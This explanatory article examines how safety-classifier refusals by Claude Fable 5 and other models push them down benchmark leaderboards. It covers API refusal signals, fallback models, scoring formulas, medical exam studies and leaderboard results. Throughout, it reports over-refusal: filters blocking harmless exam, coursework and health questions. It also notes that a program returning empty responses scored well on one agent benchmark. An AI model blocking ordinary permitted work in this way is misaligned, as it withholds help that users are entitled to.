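# When safety refusals push a stronger AI model down a leaderboard

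## How a safety refusal becomes a lost mark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing artificial intelligence models, and a leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their benchmark scores. The score is usually the share of questions a model gets right, so an unanswered question lowers the score as much as a wrong answer does. This made little difference when models answered almost everything. It matters more when a developer releases a strong model behind filters that block some requests on safety grounds, because the model then loses marks on questions it might well have answered correctly. If it loses enough marks, it ranks below less capable models, a result called rank inversion.

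Many of the documented cases involve Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Anthropic presented it as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available, and launched it with new safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests or outputs and can stop the main model from responding. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (the use of one model's outputs to train a competing one). Anthropic tuned them cautiously and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, which is known as over-refusal. It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers ordinary use across all subjects. Because Anthropic set the classifiers to catch most requests about biology and chemistry, the share of blocked questions on a biology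 benchmark can be many times higher.

Evaluators of such a model have to decide whether to measure its capability, which is what it can do when it attempts the task, or its deployability, which is how much of that capability users of the released product get with its safeguards on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how independent testers divided over Fable 5. Some tried for a "pure" evaluation of the model alone, while others ran a "practical" one that included refusals and any answers from a substitute model. According to the article, a score without the filters describes a product that the public cannot use, while a score with them may go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts the filters.

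### Five outcomes

A benchmark question sent to a model can end in five ways: a correct answer, a wrong answer, a safety refusal, an abstention or a technical failure. In a safety refusal, the model or a filter around it declines the request because of possible harm or because a policy forbids it. In an abstention, the model declines because it is unsure or because the question has no answer. A technical failure happens when, for instance, the server is overloaded or the reply reaches a length limit before giving an answer.

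Researchers define abstention differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on abstention, defines it as any refusal to answer a query. The survey models the decision with three functions, each from 0 to 1: how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response accord with human values. If any function is 0, the system abstains completely. By this definition, a model abstains both when it declines to explain a cyberattack and when it admits it does not know a date. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around unanswerable questions, uses a narrower concept. Its grading instructions list "I don't know" and "I am not sure" as typical abstentions and treat them as the desired reply when a question has no answer.

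The narrower sense is more useful for reading a leaderboard, because an abstention is evidence about the model's knowledge, or at least about its estimate of that knowledge, while a safety refusal mostly reflects what the developer decided the model should refuse.

Most benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines a group of common benchmarks and finds none that rewards abstaining. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a mark on average and declining earns nothing, so a developer who trains a model against such scores will get a model that guesses. A classifier outside the model blocks questions regardless of this incentive, so even a model that would always have guessed loses marks.

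Web agents are models that carry out tasks in a browser. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) relays an observation by Kapoor and colleagues that current graders give the same zero to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks the user's credit card.

Some evaluators distinguish unanswered questions from wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, which runs a widely read leaderboard, includes a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience in its index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the grader labels each answer correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, and the test's net score subtracts points for wrong answers but leaves abstentions neutral. However, the index uses two other figures from the test instead of the net score. One is the proportion of correct answers, which unanswered questions still lower.

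The company handles technical failures differently. Its software retries a failed request up to 30 times, and staff review by hand any that still fail. The company does not publish results that persistent failures have distorted. It says a model's score may fall if every available interface to the model blocks a question, but judges the effect "not material". That judgment is easier to accept for an index covering many subjects than for a test confined to biology.

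### Where a refusal arises

In the simplest kind of safety refusal, the model itself, trained to decline some requests, writes an ordinary reply saying it cannot help. Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals* lists this as a standard text response with no special code to mark it, so an evaluator has to recognise it from the wording. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) searched every reply from every model they tested for the same fixed set of refusal phrases.

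A filter can act before the model has produced anything, so that the evaluator receives no text, or it can cut an answer off partway through. Anthropic tells developers to treat a partial answer as incomplete and discard it. Okonkwo and colleagues gave Fable 5 2,450 text questions from MedXpertQA, a test at the level of specialist medical boards, and it refused 305 of them. In 266 of those cases (87.2%) the reply was empty, which the researchers interpret as a block before generation. The other 39 replies contained substantial clinical reasoning that the filter had cut off.

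Other companies' systems intervene at the same two points but report it differently. For Gemini models on its cloud platform, Google distinguishes prompts that its filters block before the model sees them from responses that they block afterwards. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a Gemini request blocked by a safety filter returns a 400 error, one of the codes that web services use to report a failed request. A test program that groups all errors together will record this safety refusal as a technical failure. It may then retry the question or drop it, whereas a model from another company would have scored zero.

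OpenAI runs an additional check on some requests about cybersecurity or biology. It tells developers that if the check fails, the request stops and no text appears. For GPT-5.6, the request, the response or the account's recent history can trigger a check. After an account sends a high volume of biology or cybersecurity requests that OpenAI's systems consider risky, OpenAI may temporarily check every request from that account to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, whatever the subject. An evaluator who runs a thousand biology questions in an afternoon could resemble such an account, and OpenAI might then also check requests from the next benchmark, even if it is unrelated.

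### One refusal, step by step

Most evaluators reach a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier declines a request to Fable 5, the API returns status code 200, which means success, and an empty list in the field that should hold the answer. A second field, the stop reason, normally shows that the model finished its reply or ran out of space, but here it is "refusal". A third field gives the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a one-sentence explanation.

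Anthropic has five categories for refusals, though a refusal can also have no category. Two of them concern the company's commercial interests or the model's inner workings more than public danger. One covers help with building competing AI models. The other, "reasoning_extraction", covers prompts that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the reply, and Anthropic's examples include a scratchpad section that the model fills in before it answers. An evaluator whose prompt requires a scratchpad could therefore get refusals on harmless questions. Anthropic notes that benign work can also trigger the categories for cybersecurity, biology, competing models and general harms.

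Because a refusal returns a success code, software that watches for errors will not notice it, and Anthropic warns developers about this. Refusals are also labelled "succeeded" in large batch jobs, which evaluators may use to run a long benchmark. An empty reply is not enough to identify a refusal either. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes how Claude models occasionally return an empty reply with the ordinary stop reason, usually because of how the developer arranged the preceding messages. Only the stop reason distinguishes this technical failure from a safety refusal.

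When a model refuses a request, the request can be passed to another model, usually a weaker one, that answers instead. This is called fallback. In Anthropic's own apps it is automatic, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers for Fable 5. Through the API, the developer has to turn it on, and can either let Anthropic choose a substitute for each refusal category or name up to three models for the API to try in order. For some categories, including "reasoning_extraction", Anthropic recommends no substitute and the refusal stands.

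Only a classifier's refusal triggers the substitution. If Fable 5's server is overloaded, the developer gets the error. If the substitute is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal. Batch jobs do not support this automatic fallback, and a batch item submitted with it returns an error.

When the substitute does answer, the response includes its name and a list of attempts showing that Fable 5 declined, so an evaluator who reads those fields can tell the two models' answers apart. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's system may send later turns of that conversation to the substitute without trying Fable 5 again. If the filter acts partway through a streamed answer, the substitute continues from the text already written, and the answer contains text from both models.

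OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement, in which classifiers send high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead lets users choose to retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, and promises not to switch models without telling them.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, maintains Inspect, a software framework for running model evaluations. *Fallbacks*, a page of the Inspect documentation, explains that the software treats a refusal by default as ordinary model output. The question is then scored like any other, "typically scoring zero, which is indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Inspect uses a fallback model only if the evaluator names one, but it has options for recording refusals or stopping on them.

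Okonkwo and colleagues told models to end each multiple-choice reply with a line giving the letter of their answer. An empty reply has no such line, so a program that looks only for the right letter would score it the same as a wrong answer, which is why zero is the usual result. The researchers avoided this by checking for refusals separately. The institute is right to say "typically", because a badly designed grader can give credit for an empty reply. *Designing for Doubt* cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which a program that returned only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, a test of agents, and beat GPT-4o.

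### Three scores and the inversion condition

Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of a benchmark's *N* questions, answers the rest, and gets a share *a* of those answers right. It then has *a*(1 − *r*)*N* correct answers. If a fallback model takes the refused questions and gets a share *b* of them right, it adds *brN* more. An evaluator can turn these counts into three different scores.

| Score | Formula | What happens to a refused question |
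|---|---|---|
| Refusals-as-errors | (1 − *r*)*a* | It stays in the total and earns zero |
| Answered-only | *a* | It drops out of the total |
| Blended | (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb* | It earns whatever the fallback model's answer earns |

The refusals-as-errors score fairly measures how deployable the model is for a customer who uses the API with no fallback. The blended score does the same for a customer with fallback switched on, but it partly reflects another model's answers. The answered-only score comes closest to measuring capability, but it covers only the questions the filter let through.

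Now take a rival that refuses nothing and scores *w*, where *w* is lower than *a*. Under refusals-as-errors scoring, the stronger model falls below this rival when

(1 − *r*)*a* < *w*.

Dividing both sides by *a* gives 1 − *r* < *w*/*a*, and therefore

*r* > 1 − *w*/*a*.

The right-hand side equals (*a* − *w*)/*a*, the stronger model's lead as a fraction of its own score. A model that gets 90% of its answered questions right can refuse up to a third of the benchmark before it falls behind a rival on 60%, but only about 5.6% before it falls behind a rival on 85%. On an easy benchmark, where the best models score close together near the top, the limit can be very low. With 97% against 96%, it is just over 1%. Okonkwo and colleagues observed inversions of this kind on medical questions, where the newest Claude model came last of four. If the rival also refuses a share *s* of the questions, its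 score falls too, and the condition becomes (1 − *r*)*a* < (1 − *s*)*w*, where *w* is now the rival's accuracy on the questions it answered.

Fallback makes inversion harder. The blended score is an average of *a* and *b*, weighted by the number of questions each model answered, so it can fall below *w* only if *b* is below *w*. In that case, the stronger model falls behind when *r* > (*a* − *w*)/(*a* − *b*).

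In an example with 100 questions, Model A refuses 20 and gets 72 of the other 80 right. Model B answers all 100 and gets 78 right, so it ranks above Model A if refusals count as wrong. If a fallback model takes the 20 questions Model A refused, it gets 14 right, which raises Model A's score to 86 and puts it above Model B.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | In first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals-as-errors | 72 of 100 (72%) | 78 of 100 (78%) | Model B |
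| Answered-only | 72 of 80 (90%) | 78 of 100 (78%) | Model A |
| Blended | 86 of 100 (86%) | 78 of 100 (78%) | Model A |

Under this condition, Model A falls behind Model B when its refusal rate exceeds 1 − 0.78/0.90, or about 13.3%. If Model A kept its 90% accuracy on the questions it answered, it would still lead with 13 refusals but trail with 14, and it has 20. The fallback model needs six correct answers on those 20 questions to bring the blended score level with Model B's, and it gets more than twice that many.

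Model A's 90% on the questions it answered is not conclusive evidence that it is the more capable model. With its filters off, it would have scored between 72 and 92, depending on how many of the 20 refused questions it got right, and Model B's 78 lies inside that range. The two answered-only scores also come from different sets of questions. A matched-item comparison removes that difference by scoring both models only on the questions both answered, here the 80 that Model A did not refuse.

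If Model B got 60 of those 80 right and 18 of the other 20, then Model A leads by 72 to 60 on the questions both answered, and its lower place under refusals-as-errors scoring is an inversion, at least on those questions. But Model B could also have reached 78 by getting 74 of the 80 right and only 4 of the other 20, if the filter happened to block the hardest questions. Model A would then trail by 72 to 74 on the questions both answered, and its 90% would reflect an easier set of questions more than greater ability. Every figure in the table is the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs question-by-question results to tell them apart.

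## Medical exams on which the newest model came last

Okonkwo and colleagues published their medical tests of Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, with enough detail for readers to check some of the rankings question by question. They compared it with two earlier Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and with OpenAI's GPT-5 on eight biomedical benchmarks. Four benchmarks use only text, and the other four pair each question with a medical image. The researchers asked each model every question once and scored the replies against fixed answer keys rather than using an AI judge.

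Three of the text benchmarks are multiple choice. MedQA has 1,273 four-option questions like those on the American medical licensing exam. PubMedQA has 1,000 questions, each about a summary of a research study, with yes, no or maybe as the possible answers. MedXpertQA Text has specialist-level questions with ten options each.

| Benchmark | Fable 5, refused | Fable 5, refusals-as-errors score | Fable 5, answered-only score | Rivals, all questions |
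|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | about 90% to 95% |
| PubMedQA | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | about 75% to 80% |
| MedXpertQA Text | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | all below 57.7% |

Fable 5, the newest model, came last on MedQA and PubMedQA when refusals were counted as errors. The researchers state that it scored 10 to 15 percentage points below all three rivals on both tests, and the rivals' ranges are calculated from that gap. Fable 5 came first on MedXpertQA Text.

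The inversion condition explains why Fable 5 fell behind on MedQA and PubMedQA but not on MedXpertQA Text. On MedQA, Fable 5 could refuse at most about 7% of questions without falling behind a rival scoring 90%, and under 2% against a rival scoring 95%, but it refused 17.4%. For the same rival scores, the limits on PubMedQA were about 8% and 2%, and it refused 20.0%. On MedXpertQA Text, refusals lowered Fable 5's score by about eight points, but its answered-only score led every rival's by more than that.

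The limits on MedQA are low because the test no longer separates the best models well. MedQA has just seven questions that only Fable 5, of the four models, answered correctly, compared with 134 on MedXpertQA Text.

Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that the apparent decline on MedQA and PubMedQA comes from counting refusals as wrong answers. The MedQA counts support this conclusion, since Fable 5 refused 222 of the 258 questions it was marked wrong on and answered only 36 incorrectly.

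Researchers had linked safety work to lower medical scores three years earlier. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) compared the released GPT-4 with GPT-4-base, the same model before OpenAI trained it on human feedback to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. They reported that the base model scored 3 to 5 points higher. On the four-option American questions in MedQA, with no worked examples in the prompt, the base model scored 84.5% and the released model 78.9%. However, the released model did slightly better on one set of professional medicine questions.

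Okonkwo and colleagues attribute this loss of accuracy to safety tuning. The 2023 comparison cannot isolate the effect of that tuning, because the same training also taught GPT-4 to follow instructions. The loss also differed from most of Fable 5's because training had changed GPT-4 itself, so turning off a filter would not have restored its earlier accuracy.

### What Fable 5 refused

Fable 5 refused a substantial share of questions on six of the eight benchmarks, although the count in the paper's discussion is five. The refusal rates ranged from 8.0% on the image questions in MedXpertQA to 99.4% on RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis. Okonkwo and colleagues had expected refusals mainly on open-ended questions, but the model also refused multiple-choice questions.

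On MedQA, the refusals were mostly on basic science questions in subjects such as anatomy, physiology and pharmacology, which the first part of the American medical licensing exam covers. Refusals were also concentrated in basic science on the MedXpertQA image questions, which use a separate system of category labels. On PathVQA, a test of pathology images, Fable 5 refused 71 of 171 questions, including some that asked only for a description of the picture, and the researchers found no pattern when they read through the refusals.

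In RareBench, the model must give a free-text diagnosis from a list of a patient's signs and symptoms. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, and the researchers could score only six. They suspected that the clinical role in their prompt might be causing the refusals, so they removed it and reran the refused cases. Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115. Removing the role prevented at most 104 refusals, or 9.3%, and some of those cases may have changed by chance because the researchers ran each prompt only once.

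The researchers also report that refusals on RareBench varied by disease, with Fable 5 refusing nearly all cases of inherited metabolic disease but answering autoimmune cases in adults much more often. They attribute these rates to the original prompt. However, the rates for the separate groups add up to 1,011 refusals out of 1,115 cases, which is the total for the rerun with the neutral prompt. The original prompt could hardly have produced such a difference, since Fable 5 refused all but at most seven cases in the whole benchmark. The variation by disease was therefore measured with the neutral prompt, on cases that Fable 5 had already refused once.

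The researchers could not explain why the model refused some cases and not others. They tested whether the basic-science pattern from MedQA carried over, but refusal rates did not differ significantly between cases dominated by disease mechanisms and cases dominated by symptoms. The model also refused some cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, and answered others.

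Non-exam evidence suggests that wording or topic mattered as well as subject. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) typed 500 common health questions into the Claude website between June 9 and 12, 2026. Fable 5's filter sent 243 of them (48.6%) to Opus 4.8 before any answer appeared and cut off the answers to another 21 partway through. Fable 5 fully answered the other 236.

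The filter diverted 88.9% of questions about cancer and 26.3% of those about mental and behavioural health. It diverted 63.1% of questions about prognosis or severity and 49.6% of requests to define or explain a condition, but only one of 55 questions about diagnosis or treatment. It diverted a question about whether low blood pressure can cause blue lips, but Fable 5 answered the same question about high blood pressure. Adiniaev and colleagues caution that treatment questions also contain fewer disease terms, so they cannot tell from their data whether the filter responded to the vocabulary or to the type of question.

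This fits the results on MedQA, where most of the refusals were on questions about explanatory science, but not those on RareBench, where every case asks for a diagnosis and Fable 5 refused nearly all of them. A list of clinical signs may look more like research biology to a classifier than a worried person's question does, but neither study tested that.

An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. Fable 5's filter blocked all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It also blocked 11 in virology, nine in college chemistry and eight in college medicine. It blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The filter clearly affected ordinary coursework in the life sciences, though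 15 questions per subject are too few to show that it treated school biology more strictly than virology.

### Which safeguard was responsible

Okonkwo and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the refusals. Anthropic's biology and chemistry classifier may have blocked material far outside its stated scope, or a safeguard that Anthropic had not described may have caused the refusals. They say they cannot tell from API tests which explanation is correct.

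Both explanations assume that the classifier's stated scope is narrower than it is. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that Fable 5 hands over to Opus 4.8 on "most requests related to biology and chemistry", which includes exam questions on physiology and pharmacology. The researchers describe the classifier as aimed at knowledge that could help a malicious actor, and they cite Anthropic's example of predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Anthropic used that example in the same announcement to explain why the model's abilities worried it.

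In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, after the medical study, Anthropic says it intentionally launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked" so that people in other fields could use it sooner. The documented classifier therefore most likely did roughly what Anthropic had designed it to do.

The researchers also contrast their refusal rates, 17.4% on medical exam questions and 99.4% on RareBench, with Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions. These rates are compatible with Anthropic's figure because it is an average over all uses.

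A broad biology classifier still does not explain why Fable 5 answered more than four-fifths of the MedQA questions. The classifier must have treated most questions about patients as outside biology, and Anthropic has not published where that boundary lies. An evaluator who saved any policy area that Anthropic's API returned with a refusal could at least tell which refusals came from the biology classifier.

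Okonkwo and colleagues found that no fallback occurred in their tests. Fallback through the API happens only if the developer sets it up, so its absence is not a sign of an undocumented safeguard.

The medical study and the consumer health study probably measured much the same biology filter. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on June 12 after a US government order and brought it back on July 1. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new cybersecurity classifier, but the large update to the biology classifier did not come until August.

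### Whether Fable 5 is stronger wherever it answers

Okonkwo and colleagues also conclude that Fable 5 equals or beats every rival on every benchmark once refused questions are excluded. But they exclude those questions only for Fable 5 and keep the rivals' scores on the full tests. If the refused questions were unusually hard or easy, the comparison is uneven.

According to the published MedQA counts, Fable 5 missed 258 questions, refusing 222 and answering 36 wrongly. All three rivals got the same 215 of those 258 questions right. At most 36 of the 215 can be questions that Fable 5 answered wrongly, so it must have refused at least 179 of them. Opus 4.8, one of the rivals, therefore got at least 179 of the 222 refused questions right, and may have got all of them right.

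Opus 4.8 scored about 95% on the full MedQA, or roughly 1,210 correct answers. Subtracting its correct answers on the questions Fable 5 refused gives the number it got right among the 1,051 questions Fable 5 answered.

| Correct answers by Opus 4.8 on the 222 refused questions | Opus 4.8 on the other 1,051 | Fable 5 on the same 1,051 | In first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179 | about 1,031 (98%) | 1,015 (96.6%) | Opus 4.8 |
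| 222 | about 988 (94%) | 1,015 (96.6%) | Fable 5 |

It is therefore unclear from the published figures which model did better. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the refused questions as on the test overall, Fable 5 would lead by one to two points. Sampling error on a test of this size is about one point either way, so even that lead would be small. The counts do rule out a deficit for Fable 5 anywhere near the 15 points it shows when refusals are scored as errors.

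The order on PubMedQA is less certain. Fable 5 refused 200 of the 1,000 questions and got 650 of the other 800 right, or 81.3%. A rival that got 750 of the 1,000 right could have scored anywhere from 69% on those 800, if it got all the refused questions right, to 94%, if it got none of them right. Fable 5's score is near the middle of that range. The extremes are unlikely, but only the results on individual questions could settle which model did better.

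On MedXpertQA Text, the overall scores are enough to show that Fable 5 led on the questions it answered, even without results for individual questions. It had more correct answers than any rival had on the entire test, and no rival can have more correct answers on part of the test than on all of it. The same reasoning applies to any model that leads with its refusals counted as errors, if its rivals answered everything.

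The image benchmarks include both kinds of case. If refusals count as errors, Fable 5's scores on PathVQA and MedXpertQA MM (MedXpertQA's image questions) can be calculated from the numbers of questions it answered and refused.

| Benchmark | Fable 5, refused | Fable 5, refusals-as-errors score | Fable 5, answered-only score | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | negligible | 45.8% | 45.8% | 41.9% | 35.2% | 33.5% |
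| SLAKE | negligible | 49.2% | 49.2% | 47.0% | 38.0% | 40.4% |
| PathVQA | 41.5% | about 17% | 29.3% | 21.6% | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| MedXpertQA MM | 8.0% | about 74% | 80.2% | 62.3% | 55.0% | 67.2% |

Fable 5 still leads on MedXpertQA MM when models are compared only on the 368 questions it answered, leaving out the 32 it refused. GPT-5, the nearest rival, got about 269 of the full 400 right. Even if all of those were among the 368, GPT-5 would have scored 73% on that subset, compared with Fable 5's 80.2%.

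On PathVQA, Fable 5 scores higher than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 even with its refusals counted as errors, but lower than Opus 4.8. Refusals may also have pushed Fable 5 below a weaker model here, but the scores don't establish that Fable 5 is better than Opus 4.8 on these images. Opus 4.8 answered about 37 questions correctly, and anywhere from none to all of those could be among the 71 that Fable 5 refused. Okonkwo and colleagues write that GPT-5 has a higher raw score than Fable 5 on PathVQA, but their own results show the reverse.

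VQA-RAD tests the reading of radiology images, and SLAKE covers several types of scan. Refusals hardly affect Fable 5's scores on either, and its leads over Opus 4.8 are small. On VQA-RAD the lead is seven questions out of 179, well within sampling error. On SLAKE, Opus 4.8 refused 7% of the questions, and its 47.0% score excludes them. The researchers consider the four models' SLAKE results too close to rank.

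RareBench does not usefully support the claim. Six scored cases out of 1,122 cannot show how well Fable 5 diagnoses rare diseases, especially since the filter determined which cases were scored.

A difference in settings may also have helped Fable 5. Okonkwo and colleagues asked all the models for direct answers and did not test prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, Fable 5 has a mode in which it can work through a problem before it replies, and developers cannot turn this mode off. On Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6, the same mode is off by default. Fable 5's reasoning is also hidden by default, so an evaluator may see only an answer even when the model has reasoned at length.

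The two older models therefore probably answered without this reasoning, while Fable 5 could use it. Fable 5's scores would still be valid, since its users get the reasoning too. But part of its lead, including the 18-point gap over Opus 4.8 on MedXpertQA MM, may reflect the settings more than a difference between the underlying models. Running Opus 4.8 again with its thinking mode on would show how much of that gap comes from the settings.

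Fixed answer keys remove the judgment of an AI grader, but they can penalise correct answers that use unexpected words. This may affect the image scores as well. For one abdominal scan in SLAKE, the key reads "Transverse Plane", and Fable 5 earned the mark with "Axial (transverse) plane". "Axial" and "transverse" mean the same thing here, but a strict text comparison could mark a model wrong for answering only "axial". Such mismatches may partly explain the very low scores on PathVQA.

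### The same exams with fallback, and after the August update

The MedQA counts also allow an estimate of the blended score a user would have seen with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused. Adding 179 to 222 correct answers from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5's 1,015 gives a total of 1,194 to 1,237, or about 94% to 97%. This assumes that Opus 4.8 would repeat the answers it gave when tested alone. With this fallback on, Fable 5 would score within about two points of Opus 4.8, above or below, instead of 15 points behind.

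The blended score uses Opus 4.8's answers to the questions Fable 5 refused, so those questions add the same marks to it as to Opus 4.8's own score. Any difference between the two scores comes from the questions Fable 5 answered. Anyone who could run Fable 5 with and without this fallback, and Opus 4.8 alone, would learn which model is better on those questions without seeing the individual results.

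With fallback, Opus 4.8 would have answered 1,115 of the 1,122 RareBench cases. The two models' results would have been almost impossible to tell apart, and a leaderboard score credited to Fable 5 would have almost entirely reflected Opus 4.8's answers.

Anthropic reported that its August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products, especially on everyday health questions and educational material, but it gave no figure for medical exams. If Fable 5's refusals on MedQA fell by the same proportion, from 17.4% to 2.6%, and its accuracy on answered questions stayed the same, it would score about 94% with refusals counted as errors. That is still slightly below Opus 4.8's 95%, so even a large improvement in the filter might not put Fable 5 ahead on a benchmark this easy.

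The remaining restrictions concern research more than clinical care. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the subjects where Fable 5 and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, often hand over to another model. Claude Opus 5 is now the substitute for biology. Anthropic advises against using any of the three Fable models for professional biology research or drug development.

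The refusal rate can also depend on the software that presents the tasks. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, tested Fable 5.1 on SpatialBench-Verified, a set of biological data-analysis tasks. The model refused 49.3% of the time in a program called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code. If refusals count as errors, a rival that never refused would need just over half of Fable 5.1's accuracy on the tasks it answered to overtake it in Pi. In Claude Code, the rival would need more than four-fifths.

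## Second place or ninety-fourth: two leaderboards and a fallback model

Okonkwo and colleagues ran Fable 5 with no substitute model, so the questions it refused went unanswered. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, two companies that test and rank AI models, both switched fallback on when they tested Fable 5 for its June 2026 launch. Their headline scores therefore count Opus 4.8's answers to refused questions as Fable 5's. Vals AI also published a second score that treats refusals as failures, while Artificial Analysis published the share of tasks that went to Opus 4.8.

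### The two scores on GPQA Diamond

Vals AI's two scores for Fable 5 differed most on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

The two scores imply that Fable 5 refused between 37.6% and 44.4% of the test, or about 75 to 88 of the 198 questions. The 37.62-point gap between the scores comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so Fable 5 must have refused at least that share. It got 55.56% of the test right by itself, so it could have refused at most the remaining 44.4%.

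The same arithmetic limits how accurate each model could have been on the questions it answered. If Fable 5 refused as few questions as possible, it answered 62.4% of the test and got 89.1% of those questions right. If it refused more, it got the same number right from fewer attempts, so its accuracy on the questions it answered was higher.

| Share of GPQA Diamond refused | Fable 5 on the questions it answered | Opus 4.8 on the questions Fable 5 refused |
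|---|---|---|
| 37.6% (lowest possible) | 89.1% | 100% |
| 40.7% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| 44.4% (highest possible) | 100% | 84.7% |

The middle row, which applies if Opus 4.8 did as well on the refused questions as on the whole test, is the most plausible of the three. Biology is the smallest of the test's three subjects, so a refusal rate near 40% implies that the filter blocked many chemistry questions too. That fits Anthropic's description of the launch classifier, which covered both subjects.

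Fable 5 scored at least 89% on the questions it answered, so it is very unlikely that 93 models were really better at these questions. But the 93.18% score is weak evidence that Fable 5 was better than its fallback model, Opus 4.8. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) lists 92.42% for Opus 4.8 working alone. The 0.76-point difference amounts to one and a half questions, and each score has a standard error of nearly two points.

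As in the MedQA estimate, if Opus 4.8 repeats its earlier answers, the difference comes only from the questions Fable 5 answered. On those questions, the difference is 1.2 to 1.4 points. A customer choosing a model for questions like these would have little reason to prefer Fable 5, which cost twice as much per token (the unit of text developers charge for).

A difference of one and a half questions can still move a model several places. Later in the year, when the GPQA table held 138 models, Fable 5 ranked tenth with 93.18% and Opus 4.8 ranked sixteenth with 92.42%.

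Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists three other benchmarks on which fallback had a noticeable effect: Terminal-Bench 2.1, MMLU Pro and MMMU. Fable 5 ranked first on all three at launch, and on two of them its lead over Opus 4.8 is large relative to the standard errors. It scored 91.50% against 89.58% on MMLU Pro, a broad academic exam with a standard error of about 0.3 points. On MMMU, which pairs questions with images, it scored 89.31% against 86.59%, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, so those questions cannot explain the leads unless Opus 4.8 happened to do better on them the second time. Fable 5 was therefore probably the stronger model on the questions it answered itself in both tests.

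Vals AI's *Methodology* explains that for a benchmark run once, the standard error comes from the spread of scores across questions and leaves out variation from prompts and deployment settings. Fallback is a deployment setting, so the standard errors don't show how much it matters. On GPQA Diamond, fallback changed Fable 5's score by 37.62 points, about 19 times the standard error reported with the score.

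### Why the Vals Index hardly changed

The company's overall ranking, the Vals Index, combines results from several benchmarks. Fable 5 scored 75.14% on it with fallback and 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. This 0.22-point difference is far smaller than the drop on GPQA Diamond because of which benchmarks the index includes.

In a weighted average, a fall on one benchmark lowers the total by that fall times the benchmark's weight. If GPQA Diamond had a weight of just 1%, its 37.62-point fall would have taken 0.38 points off the index, which is more than the index lost in total. Its weight is therefore at most about 0.6%, and almost certainly zero. The index focuses on economically useful work, and Fable 5's filters rarely interfered with the tasks Vals AI chose to represent that work.

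The small change in the index is good news for a law firm or a bank, whose work resembles those tasks. A chemistry company would learn more from the GPQA result. None of them could tell from the index alone that Fable 5 refused about two-fifths of another test in the same suite.

### Fable 5.1 and the reverse-engineering test

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, after loosening the biology filter. Vals AI still found frequent refusals on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity. This time it configured two substitutes, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives five pairs of scores.

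| Benchmark | Blended score | Score with fallback-assisted tasks as failures | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% | 12.21 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 5.99 |
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% | 1.02 |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% | 0.96 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67% | 5.83% | 0.84 |

The index figures are lower than Fable 5's in June, probably because Vals AI had changed the mix of benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks, the newer model's blended score was higher, at 85.02% against 80.52%.

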